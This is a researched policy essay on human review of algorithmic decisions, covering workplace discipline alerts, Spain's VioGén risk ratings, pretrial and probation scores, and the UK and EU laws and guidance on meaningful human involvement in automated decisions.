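The change to human review may matter most. A reviewer at the care home could see no scans in the log between 2 and 4 am and report that the data support the alert. This would seem to count as corroboration, even though the log would look the same if the scanner had broken. An independent investigator would be more likely to speak to the night worker and the colleague on his shift. The law lists witness interviews and personnel files among the sources a reviewer may use, but does not require any of them.

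Corroboration will work better when the fact the AI system lacks is on file. In an example from National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, a system that reads timecards labels an employee a chronic absentee. The reviewer finds in the employee's file that the absences were protected leave, so the employer has to drop the allegation.

Employees may also learn about the system too late, because notice is due only when the employer announces its decision. Someone could go through a hearing without knowing that a score had started the case. The law does not define "primarily", but once someone shows that an employer used a system, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on it or that it followed the rules. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, and can seek a civil penalty of $500 per violation and sue for damages. The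 law would probably not help drivers like those in the Amsterdam case if they are independent contractors.

### Whether consistent tools reduce favouritism

Employers can reasonably reply that badge records limit favouritism by managers. Without the log, a manager might overlook two missed hours by a friend and report the same gap by someone she dislikes. Business groups that opposed SB 947 argued that it would discourage the development of tools that "can help combat bias in decision making". Evidence from another field offers some support, since child-protection workers in Allegheny County varied less in their decisions after the county gave them a risk score. Records can also clear people. A door log might prove that the night worker was in a resident's room at 3 am.

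But consistent measurement can still be unfair. The Assembly committee describes a company that put AI cameras in its delivery vans to assess how safely people drove. The cameras penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, and some lost their bonuses as a result. The same rule applied to every driver, but those on busy city routes were presumably cut off more often. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* mentions a complaint that may involve a similar problem. Employees at Meta alleged that AI tools used to select people for redundancy disproportionately chose those who had taken medical leave. This is only an allegation, and it concerns lay-offs rather than discipline, but it could happen if a tool compared everyone's output over a year without allowing for the months that some people were away.

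Managers can still show favouritism when they use a tool, because they choose whom to monitor, which alerts to pursue, whose explanation to believe and how severe a sanction to impose. An employer that says its tool has made discipline fairer can test this by comparing what each manager did with, say, 200 alerts about missed checks. If one manager opened a formal case after 40% of alerts and another after 5%, with similar staff and shifts, favouritism may have persisted. The employer should also have someone investigate a random sample of dismissed alerts and a sample of those that led to a sanction, starting each time with the worker's own account of the night.

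## Risk ratings and changes to them

A reviewer can check only the information behind a risk rating, how the tool combined that information and whether the rating's consequences suit the person. The rating concerns something that hasn't happened yet, so the reviewer can't check it against events, as a disciplinary panel can with an alert.

### How answers become a rating

Police in most of Spain have used the VioGén system since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will commit further violence against the same partner or ex-partner, including threats and breaches of court orders. Catalonia and the Basque Country use their own tools.

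When a woman in Spain reports violence, an officer fills in a form. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), an evaluation by Valencian academics, describes a version with 35 items covering the history of violence, the man's behaviour, the woman's vulnerability, any children and aggravating circumstances. The tool gives each answer a weight and adds up the weights, according to *The External Audit of the VioGen System* by Eticas, a group that audits algorithms. The Interior Ministry keeps the weights secret.

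Cut-offs then divide the scores into bands, each with a different level of protection. Women in the lower bands mainly received follow-up calls. Higher bands led to police patrols and tracking of the man's movements, and extreme cases led to 24-hour surveillance, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation.

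Setting the cut-offs takes judgement as well as mathematics. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, an Interior Ministry book, acknowledges that designers have to decide how many false alarms and missed cases to accept. VioGén's designers accepted many false alarms so that few women in danger would go without protection.

A cut-off can also turn a small change in score into a large change in how the police respond. Suppose a tool has a maximum of 48 points, like the Basque police questionnaire described in AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country*, and "high" starts at 24. Elena, an invented victim, scores 24. By her next assessment, one of her ex-partner's threats is too old for the form to count, so she loses a point and becomes "medium". Under Spain's current rules, the police would have 30 days to reassess her instead of seven.

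That one point is much smaller than the uncertainty in the score. The Interior Ministry's book reports that agreement between people completing VioGén's form was 0.734, where 1 is perfect. If the invented tool were equally consistent, and women's scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, the typical error in one officer's score would be

8 × √(1 − 0.734) ≈ 4.1 points

If Elena's average score across many officers were 24, about 45% of them would still score her below the cut-off. Anyone who later reads only "medium" on her file cannot tell that she was one point short of "high".

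### Raising and lowering a rating

Elena loses protection if the police wrongly lower her rating, while a man on probation loses some of his freedom if his officer wrongly raises his. An attack on Elena would probably lead to an inquiry into who lowered her rating and why, but the man would attend extra appointments and nobody would investigate, because nothing had happened. Staff therefore have a reason not to lower a high rating.

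Ratings can also persist because each assessment starts from the last one. An officer who opens a file marked "high" starts with that rating as an anchor, and the best evidence for lowering it may be only that several quiet months have passed. Low ratings can also persist because the police contact low-rated women less often and so have fewer chances to hear about new threats.

An old rating may also be a poor guide to present danger. Martínez Garay describes a 2016 study of 407 VioGén cases. Of the 20 women who reported new violence within three months, the tool had identified 17 (85%) by rating them above the lowest band. Of the 49 who reported it within six months, the tool had identified only about 30 (61%).

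Some rules let staff change a rating in only one direction. Under an instruction from Spain's state secretariat for security (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025), officers may raise a VioGén rating but not lower it. They may raise it if they have evidence the form does not cover and think the woman needs more protection. The instruction describes the officer as agreeing or disagreeing with the system, but an officer who thinks a rating is too high cannot act on that view.

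The Interior Ministry's book argues that false alarms are acceptable because police protection focuses on the victim and barely restricts the man. That is a good reason for a one-way rule within the police, but it is weak in court, where judges can also consider the rating when deciding on restraining orders or pre-trial detention. Martínez Garay found no sign that judges generally relied on the rating for this, but warned that they might do so more in future. If they did, accepting false alarms to protect women would also mean detaining some men unnecessarily. In probation, the same one-way rule would let staff add restrictions but never remove them.

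The Spanish rule also does not prevent wrong downgrades. As a case continues, officers complete a follow-up form, and the system can lower the rating based on the new answers. An officer can reverse this only if she notices a reason to. The police tell the court about the result only when the rating has gone up, so a judge who might have questioned a downgrade may never hear of it.

### Women killed after a low rating

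Officers leave VioGén's rating unchanged in about 95% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* traces this figure to a 2014 study, and officials gave The New York Times the same figure a decade after that study. Juan José López-Ossorio, a psychologist who has worked on VioGén since its early years, told ABC News that officers with a lot of experience with the tool tend to trust its result.

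The 95% figure is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks. Officers cannot lower a rating, and they need evidence from outside the form to raise one. If only 5% of cases contained such evidence, officers would be right to leave the other 95% of ratings unchanged. To know whether officers rely on the tool too much, researchers would have to find out how many unchanged ratings should have been higher, and no published study appears to have done this.

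There is better evidence that low ratings can be dangerously wrong. According to government figures in a New York Times report copied by the AI Incident Database, since 2007 men had killed at least 247 women whom the police had already assessed with VioGén. The newspaper found that 55 of the women in a judicial review of 98 of these killings had been rated negligible or low risk. Martínez Garay notes that the government does not publish the ratings of murdered women, so outsiders cannot check the 55 against official statistics.

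Most women were in the two lowest bands, so many of the killings would fall in those bands even if the ratings were informative. The table combines Martínez Garay's counts for women born in Spain and abroad with the reassessment deadlines in the 2025 instruction.

| Rating | Active cases in 2021 | Share | Reassessment deadline since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible ("not appreciable") | 31,472 | 45% | Band abolished |
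| Low | 29,055 | 42% | 60 days with court measures in force, 90 without |
| Medium | 8,353 | 12% | 30 days |
| High | 578 | 0.8% | 7 days |
| Extreme | 11 | 0.02% | 72 hours |

The two lowest risk bands contained 87% of active cases but 56% of the killings in the judicial review. If women were spread across the bands in similar proportions when the killings took place, a woman rated medium or above was about five times as likely to be killed as one rated lower. The comparison is rough because the killings took place over many years. It suggests that the ratings were informative, but that the police could not safely treat a low rating as a reason to stop asking questions.

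Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that only 3% of women were rated medium or above. In Martínez Garay's figures for active cases, the share was 13% in 2021. Eticas may have used a different group of women, but 3% is too low for the active caseload.

### Why reported violence is an imperfect test

According to Interior Ministry figures in the New York Times report, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. Martínez Garay also describes a study that followed the women behind 7,147 new complaints for ten months. Of the women who reported violence again, the tool had identified 79% as at risk, but only 17% of all the women it identified as at risk reported violence again.

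The other 83% were not all false alarms. The Interior Ministry's book describes the aim for women above the low band as "predicting in order to be wrong", because the police hope to prevent the predicted attack. In the same study, 38.7% of 194 women without police protection reported further violence, compared with 13.6% of those who had it. Martínez Garay takes this as evidence that protection works but notes that the comparison group was small. It also consisted of women whose closed cases the police had reopened because of a new complaint. Choosing them this way could make protection look more effective than it was.

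A woman may also suffer further violence without reporting it. In ministry data on about 32,000 cases, 18% of women born in Spain reported new violence within a year, against 9% of women born abroad. The ministry told the researchers that this is why country of origin has no weight in the score. But between 2015 and 2021, relative to population, men killed about five times as many foreign-born women as Spanish-born women after the women had made a complaint. Foreign-born women were only about 1.9 times as likely to have an active rating of medium or above.

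Martínez Garay suggests that some foreign-born women may not go back to the police after a first complaint, for example because they fear deportation or depend on the man for money. If so, the data make them look safer than they are. The number of killings is small, and both courts and police decide on protection, so the comparison does not prove that the score is at fault. An officer could still ask a woman directly whether anything would stop her from calling again.

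### What changed in VioGén's 2025 version

Spain introduced a new platform, VioGén-2, in October 2024, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025). The accompanying police rules took effect on 30 June 2025. An official quoted by the same ministry said the forms had new indicators and that better calibration reduced the risk of error. No independent test of that claim appears to be available yet.

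The new rules abolished the "not appreciable" band, partly because some women in it were later seriously attacked. "Low" now means the risk expected for an average woman in a specific group of victims, not the risk in the general population. The change removes a misleading label, but Elena is better off only if the police also contact her more often or offer her more help.

Much of the rest of the 2025 instruction combines earlier rules in one document. Officers still complete the form themselves and should try to compare the woman's account with other sources. They can still close a low-risk case only after contacting her at least once and reassessing the risk. They should also mark as few answers as possible "don't know". They must tell the woman her rating and the main reasons for it, which gives her a chance to point out something they have missed. Some complex cases go through a period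 of supervision before they close.

An earlier change, from 2019, lets the system raise some ratings automatically. A second scale measures signs of lethal violence, and if it indicates a high risk, the system moves a woman from one of the two lowest bands to medium or high. The developers found that the scale identified 81% to 84% of killings, but only in the old cases they had used to build and test it. It also wrongly flagged about 40% of the other cases. Because killings are so rare, a similar error rate in everyday use would produce thousands of false alarms for each correct one.

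Victims' groups and judges cautiously welcomed the overhaul. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) quotes the judge Victoria Rosell, who thought health and education data could make the system more accurate. Natalia Morlas, who leads the victims' group Somos Más, hoped for better assessments but said a victim "has to be treated by people, not by machines".

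### How scores changed decisions before trial

American courts have been using scores that affect people's liberty for longer. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what conditions. Many courts give the judge a score for how likely the defendant is to miss court or be arrested again.

Green and Chen tested how people use these scores in two experiments. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), 554 online participants each read descriptions of 25 real defendants and predicted these outcomes. Those who saw the tool's score still made less accurate predictions than the tool alone. They also judged both their own accuracy and the tool's poorly. Seeing the score raised their predictions more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white ones. Participants may therefore have introduced a racial difference through how closely they followed the score.

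The second experiment, *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), had 2,140 participants and tested decisions as well as predictions. Seeing a score made participants' predictions more accurate but also changed how much weight they gave to risk. In detention decisions, they reacted more strongly to increases in risk, which widened the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In decisions about government home-improvement loans, they became more cautious and gave 8.3% less aid.

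The participants were members of the public, so judges might behave differently. But the result suggests that a prominent number, even an accurate one, may distract a judge from other things she has to consider, such as the presumption of innocence and whether the defendant will lose his job in custody.

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a defendant's risk score, and made release without money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants unless the judge gave a reason. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examined more than a million criminal cases. The law changed how judges set bail at first, but only slightly increased the share of defendants they released. Over time the judges drifted back towards their old habits rather than simply deferring to the score. Missed court dates and offending before trial also rose. The scores had no clear effect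 on racial disparities in detention once Stevenson allowed for regional trends.

Judges may have drifted back more because of what happens after a mistake than because they distrusted the tool. If a released defendant hurts someone, the judge may face public criticism, but nobody can show that a detained defendant would have behaved well. Whatever the reason, a council that studied only the first few months after introducing a score could badly misjudge its lasting effect.

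### Probation ratings in England

Probation staff in England and Wales use OASys, the Offender Assessment System, which combines statistical scores with professional judgement. The scores estimate the chance of reoffending from facts such as age and criminal history. The officer separately rates the risk of serious harm as low, medium, high or very high. The two can differ because someone may be unlikely to reoffend but very dangerous if they do.

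These scores also have cut-offs. Official guidance has set the boundary between medium and high on the Risk of Serious Recidivism score at a 6.9% chance of a serious offence within two years. A man at 6.8% and one at 6.9% get different labels, although the difference is one extra offender per thousand men. Even at the "high" boundary, about 93 men in 100 would not commit a serious offence in that time. The Ministry of Justice has been developing a replacement for OASys, called Assess Risks, Needs and Strengths, but it will still need boundaries between its bands.

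Professional judgement can also go badly wrong. In January 2023, HM Inspectorate of Probation reported that staff had wrongly rated Jordan McSweeney as medium risk of serious harm. He murdered Zara Aleena in London in June 2022, nine days after leaving prison. According to the inspectorate, a high rating would have led to closer monitoring, better planning for his release and faster action when he missed appointments. Staff had made the judgement themselves, with years of evidence available, so a reviewer who checks only the statistical scores would not catch this kind of error.

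### Why suicide scores should not decide who gets care

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, advises clinicians in its 2022 guideline on self-harm not to use risk tools, or low, medium and high ratings, to predict suicide or repeated self-harm. It also advises against using these tools or ratings to decide whom to treat or discharge. NHS England took the same position in its 2025 guidance, *Staying safe from suicide*.

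The main reason is that the predictions are too poor to support such decisions. In *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments*, Carter and colleagues (2017) combined the results of many studies and found that 5.5% of people the tools rated high risk went on to die by suicide. A clinic that reserved treatment for this group would therefore give most of it to people who would not have died, while turning away others who would. A "low" rating can also end a conversation. Someone in distress may hear that they are not ill enough for help, although the score does not measure what help they need.

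NICE asks clinicians to plan care around the person's needs and how to keep them safe. Clinicians can still ask about suicide. A man who has just lost his home may need somewhere to stay and someone to call at night, whatever his risk score. A software supplier that adds a "suicide risk: low" label to an AI summary would bring back the rating that NICE advises against, even if the clinician never asked for it.

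The same advice would not work for every service. A hospital can offer every patient who has harmed themselves a proper assessment, but the Spanish police cannot guard 70,000 women around the clock. They have to set priorities, so it is useful to compare a score with whatever they would use instead.

### Choosing Universal Credit claims for review

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) confirmed in 2026 that it was testing machine learning to help choose which claims to review for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, staff will always make the decisions on the selected claims. The department keeps some selection criteria confidential to protect the benefit system.

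A member of staff can find that a claim the AI selected is correct, but by then the claimant has already gone through the review. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the programme, says that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. The article does not link that figure to the new model, which could reduce needless reviews if it chose claims better.

The model could also select claims unfairly. The same group says earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. If the model learns mainly from claims those tools selected, it may repeat the pattern, because nobody looked for errors in the claims they did not select. The department could test this by also reviewing a random sample of claims and comparing the error rates.

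### Whether scores predict better than people

Despite these problems, a formula always gives the same answer for the same information, and it can be more accurate than unaided judgement. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies in medicine and psychology that compared professionals with formulas or other fixed rules. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. They clearly did better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, while professionals clearly did better in only a few.

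Evidence from criminal justice is more mixed. Dressel and Farid's *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) found that members of the public predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial American tool. But those participants learned after each case whether they had been right, and probation officers rarely find out so quickly. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin et al., 2020) repeated the comparison and found that the tool did better than participants when they did not receive this feedback.

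A structured form can also perform badly. Many British police forces have used DASH, a checklist for domestic abuse that leaves the final rating largely to the officer. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) describes a 2019 study that found DASH "at best, weakly predictive" of further abuse. VioGén's published results look better, but critics point out that many of the researchers worked on VioGén with the Spanish government.

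More complex software may not help much either. *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (2021) tested an alternative on VioGén's data. According to a summary in *Identifying Risk Patterns in Brazilian Police Reports Preceding Femicides* (2024), the alternative scored 14% out of a possible 100% for identifying high-risk cases, compared with 10% for the existing method, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

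A score is most useful when an organisation must rank many people by the same outcome, can measure that outcome reliably, and uses the ranking to decide whom to see first. It is much less useful for deciding that someone needs no help. If Elena's score falls from 24 to 23, the police could reasonably visit a woman with 35 points before her, but they would still need to speak to Elena before withdrawing any of her protection.

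## What law and official guidance require of the human reviewer

Under European and British data-protection law, a decision such as a risk rating can count as automated even though a member of staff signed it, if that person contributed too little to it. This classification gives the person affected extra rights and can make the decision unlawful.

### When a signed decision still counts as automated

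Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly agrees. The person can normally contest the result, put their side and ask for a member of staff to intervene.

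Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines of 2018, European regulators rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let any organisation avoid the article by paying someone to press "approve". They said that a token gesture does not count as human involvement and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam court later took a similar view of reviews by Uber's staff.

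On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay their debts and sold the scores to banks. A rejected loan applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA would explain only its general method, and argued that it had just supplied a score and the bank had made the decision.

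The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the applicant would have nobody to ask about the score, because the bank could not explain it and the agency could say it had decided nothing.

The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells risk scores to care services whose staff almost always follow them. But the ruling concerned contracts and a score from a separate company, so its effect on scores that a public body calculates for its own staff is less clear. The court also did not say how often someone must depart from a score before they stop drawing strongly on it. The German court had found only that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case.

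An override rate would be an unreliable test because staff, such as Spanish police using VioGén, may leave a score unchanged when they have no evidence against it. Police work falls under a separate EU directive, which has its own rule on automated decisions.

### The British rules since February 2026

The SCHUFA ruling came after the UK had left the EU's legal system, so British courts may take account of it but are not bound by it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, as the lawyer Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

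A decision now counts as automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether there was such involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person. A manager who dismisses someone mainly because of a predicted "misconduct risk" would therefore have to do more to show meaningful involvement than one who used software to sort the shift records by date.

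Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, as saying that the change turns "a prohibition with exceptions" into "a right of challenge with safeguards". An organisation may now automate many significant decisions if it tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

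The rules remain much stricter for special-category data, which includes information about health, ethnicity, religion and trade-union membership. If a significant decision relies even partly on such data, an organisation can fully automate it only with the person's explicit consent, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is necessary for a contract or is required or authorised by law. Mrs Allen's file contains a lot of health information, so a council could rarely fully automate a significant decision about her. Her consent would also be doubtful if the decision were about whether she had capacity.

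The care home has more freedom with its night worker because a log of badge scans contains no special-category data. Data-protection law might therefore allow an automated dismissal if the four safeguards were in place, though unfair-dismissal law would still require a reasonable investigation. If the system also used his sickness record, the stricter rules would apply.

The 2025 Act created a legal basis for using personal data, called a recognised legitimate interest, which covers safeguarding vulnerable people. An organisation that relies on it cannot make a significant decision without meaningful human involvement. Public authorities cannot use this basis for their official tasks, but a charity that runs a helpline might rely on it.

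Police and probation services follow separate rules when they use data for law enforcement. Under the part of the Data Protection Act 2018 headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the test is again whether there was meaningful human involvement, but a decision counts as significant only if its effect is adverse. A higher rating that puts extra restrictions on a man on probation could easily qualify, and a lower rating that causes a victim to lose her protection ought to qualify too, although the police may see it as favourable. The service can withhold the four safeguards for certain reasons, such as to avoid obstructing an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

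### What counts as meaningful involvement

Parliament did not define "meaningful" in detail, and the regulator, the ICO, has not finished doing so. The ICO (2026) consulted on draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May. Mayer Brown's *The Pensions Regulator Sets Out Seven Principles For Trustees' Use Of AI* (2026) still described the guidance as a draft on 27 November 2026. A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions should follow the final version, according to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*. Organisations therefore have to follow rules already in force without a settled official interpretation of their most important phrase.

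Under the draft, human approval or oversight must be "active and meaningful", Mayer Brown reports. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* states that the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. An appeal after a driver has lost his account would therefore not qualify, however thorough.

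The social worker who opens Mrs Allen's draft referral, finds nothing plainly wrong and presses "submit" is harder to classify. She acts in time and has the authority to change the draft, but she may not have been active enough in reviewing it. Her name on the form does not show whether she was, so a court or regulator would want to know what she looked at, what else she knew and whether she had time to disagree.

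Many organisations may fail even the basic test. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment and found that they often relied solely on automated tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. Employers may be more careful when they dismiss someone, but the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also reports inconsistent practice on meaningful human involvement.

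Under the British rules, the four safeguards do not apply if a human review was good enough to count as meaningful. A person whose review barely met that standard may therefore have less right to challenge the decision under these rules than if software had made it alone. They can still ask to see their data, have errors corrected and use ordinary complaints or appeals. The rules also give organisations a reason to describe their reviewers as more involved than they are.

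The law also does little about files that software never flags. Wiggin's *Automated decision-making* explains that the rules apply only when a system makes a significant, solely automated decision about a person. The ICO proposes a broad meaning for "decision", which might include a tool's conclusion that a referral needs no action. Even so, a child whose case nobody opened is unlikely to learn that there was a decision to contest.

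### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Data-protection law covers whether a person took part in a decision. Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), adopted in 2024, adds a requirement that suppliers design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A reviewer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it.

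Article 14 also requires suppliers to provide the system in a way that enables reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on its output, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a decision. Legislation rarely names such a bias, but awareness is a weak remedy. Faulty recommendations still misled the doctors in the Pakistani trial, even though they had all taken a course on AI.

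Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This addresses the causes of poor review more directly, because a supplier can add a warning but cannot reduce a social worker's caseload. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems, most of which the Act lists in an annex according to what they are used for. Some of the four kinds of decision fit the list better than others.

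| Decision | Uses that the Act lists as high-risk | Where there is doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarding referral | Deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and services | Choosing which families to investigate is not the same as deciding who may receive a service |
| Mental capacity | None specific to capacity | A tool might count as a medical device, or a court might use one to interpret the facts |
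| Discipline at work | Decisions to end employment, and monitoring or evaluating workers' behaviour | Software that only transcribes a hearing probably falls outside |
| Discipline in education | Detecting prohibited behaviour during tests | An AI-writing detector for coursework may not be monitoring a "test" |
| Risk rating | Police assessments of who may become a victim of crime or reoffend | Scores from care services, such as the risk of a fall, are not on this part of the list |

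A system on the list is still exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not significantly affect the outcome, unless it profiles people. The more a note-writing tool infers, the harder it is for a supplier to justify calling it preparatory. The summary "does not appreciate the risk of falling", for example, would have largely settled the decision to move Mrs Allen to a care home.

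The Act's definition of AI covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs and excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A formula such as VioGén's, which adds up weighted answers, is close to that boundary, so it is unclear whether the Act covers it. It would be odd if the Act imposed fewer duties for a tool that affects 70,000 women than for a more complicated one just because its arithmetic is simple.

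None of these duties applies yet. The EU has postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act does not bind English or Scottish councils directly, but many UK companies must comply when their systems affect people in the EU, as McLaughlin, Dickie and Wallace (2026) note in *Interim Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. A council might benefit if its supplier sold the same product in the UK and the EU.

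### National guidance for social care

Britain has no equivalent AI law, so social-care staff depend more on guidance. *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (Department for Education, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, is England's first national guidance covering both children's and adults' services. It has a main document and a quick guide for practitioners. The Department for Education and the Department of Health and Social Care wrote it mainly for councils, but its principles also apply to other care organisations.

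Councils must act under the official guidance that accompanies the Care Act 2014, but this document is non-statutory, and a council does not break the law merely by departing from it. An ombudsman or a court could still ask why the council ignored national advice.

*New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026) describes principles covering "governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight". The announcement does not mention safeguarding referrals, capacity assessments or risk ratings. It gives much more space to the hours that staff in Swindon saved. Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children, stressed that practitioners' judgement should stay central, but also said of AI that organisations "must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting its use".

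The two departments call the guidance a foundation and expect to add more resources. The health department funded Lacey's discussions with councils partly to inform future guidance. Those discussions show which questions the new resources would need to cover, including whether AI summaries should be used at all in capacity and safeguarding work.

In September 2026, the Department of Health and Social Care published separate advice for care providers that is less cautious in places. It says there is little evidence that AI can write truly personalised care plans, but it also describes a sensor system that, "much like a human", can "think independently". A night worker who believes that may be less likely to check on a resident when the sensor is silent.

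Scotland's interim guidance is a letter of 17 August 2026 to the heads of councils, NHS boards and care partnerships, sent while the Scottish Government prepares a full framework. McLaughlin and colleagues write that AI should support professional judgement, that organisations should keep "appropriate human oversight" of decisions affecting people, and that higher-risk uses need more scrutiny. Their guidance is more specific about institutions than about the reviewer. They encourage every organisation to make a multidisciplinary group responsible for AI risks and to involve trade unions early. They also refer to a draft policy for Scottish councils under which ethics boards, with members of the public where possible, would approve and monitor AI projects.

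The Care Quality Commission (CQC) can enforce the existing regulations on consent, safe care and good governance whether or not AI was involved, but it does not approve particular AI products. Its *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* (2026) tells providers that AI can "enhance, but not replace human decision making", and that they should continuously monitor its outputs. Unlike most official bodies, CQC also acknowledges that human oversight can add to staff workload and that staff may lack the training to check AI outputs.

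Participants at a roundtable reported in Social Work England's *Exploring artificial intelligence (AI) in social work practice* wanted a stricter limit than the CQC's. They said regulation should state explicitly that AI should not play "any role in making decisions about someone's care". A tool that suggests "medium risk" to a social worker would breach that limit but could satisfy the CQC's. The roundtable's view is not a rule, and it would be hard to apply because even a summary can influence a decision. However, it would not rely on the reviewer to resist a suggestion after seeing it.

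### Whether oversight rules make flawed tools acceptable

All these rules assume that a person can catch a tool's mistakes. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and argues that people usually cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that requiring it makes matters worse, because it gives officials and the public a false sense of security about tools that perhaps should not be used.

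Green also argues that such policies shift blame onto the staff who use the tool. A supplier can say that its product only advises, and an agency can say that staff make the final decision. When something goes wrong, the person with the least control over the tool looks most responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

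He proposes instead that, before adopting a tool, the agency should have to justify using any algorithm for that decision and produce evidence that its reviewers can oversee the tool. The public could then examine the justification, and a democratic body would have to approve it.

The child-protection evidence suggests that Green's first claim is too general. Allegheny workers had the caller's account and the original records, so they often investigated families whose scores were wrongly low. But this is the kind of evidence Green wants each agency to produce about its own staff.

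Advance approval also cannot replace someone looking at the individual case. An ethics board might find that a tool works well for most older people, but it would not learn that Mrs Allen's hearing-aid battery was flat. People may value a human hearing for its own sake too. In the survey by Meers and colleagues, carers rated AI notes much lower when the scenario did not mention a check. But they did not need to know how good the check was, which gives some support to Green's worry about false security.

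A more practical objection is that a small council could not easily run a trial with enough serious cases to show whether its reviewers catch errors. A strict rule might also keep out useful tools while staff turned to public chatbots. Councils could share the work by testing a common product. Green's full procedure would be excessive for a tool that only formats appointment letters, but it seems reasonable for one that influences who keeps police protection.

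### Who is accountable for a wrong output

The organisation is usually accountable to the person harmed. If a council acts on a false statement about Mrs Allen, she can complain to the ombudsman, ask a court to overturn an unlawful decision, or seek compensation if the council mishandled her data. Employers are also generally liable when staff are negligent in the course of their work. The night worker would bring his unfair-dismissal claim against the care home, not the manager who believed the alert.

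The worker who approved the output is separately accountable to her employer and, if she belongs to a regulated profession, to her regulator. Social Work England's standards make social workers accountable for their practice and decisions, and require them to record how they reached those decisions. England has no statutory guidance on AI in adult social care, but these standards still apply, as Bromley Council's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* reminds its staff. In capacity work, the Mental Capacity Act protects someone who provides care only if they took reasonable steps to establish whether the person lacked capacity, and reasonably believed that the person did. Copying a tool's conclusion would be a poor way to meet either condition.

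A family case shows that an assurance that a person checked the AI's work offers little protection. Cornwall Council had applied for care orders for three children, and an independent social worker wrote expert reports. She first said that Microsoft Copilot had only helped to organise and draft her material, and that she had verified everything and took full responsibility. Two later reports contained Copilot's own comments, including a remark that one version was more likely to withstand cross-examination. She then told the court that AI had generated one whole report from her notes, but that the conclusions were hers.

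Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (2026) describes a case in which the judge could not place significant weight on an expert's evidence, partly because of her use of AI and partly because the evidence lacked rigour. The court distinguished low-risk uses of AI, such as transcription and correcting grammar, from high-risk uses that need more verification. That distinction is sensible for a report's presentation, but transcription is not always low-risk in social work, because a transcript can record "can" as "can't".

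Responsibility is less clear inside an organisation. Research for Social Work England found that it was not always obvious whether the social worker, the line manager or the software company was accountable for AI outputs, though many respondents thought social workers should answer for the accuracy of their own records. Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026) reports that the social workers in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study assumed full responsibility. The institute's researchers warned that social workers might carry a disproportionate share of the risk (Eichler, 2026).

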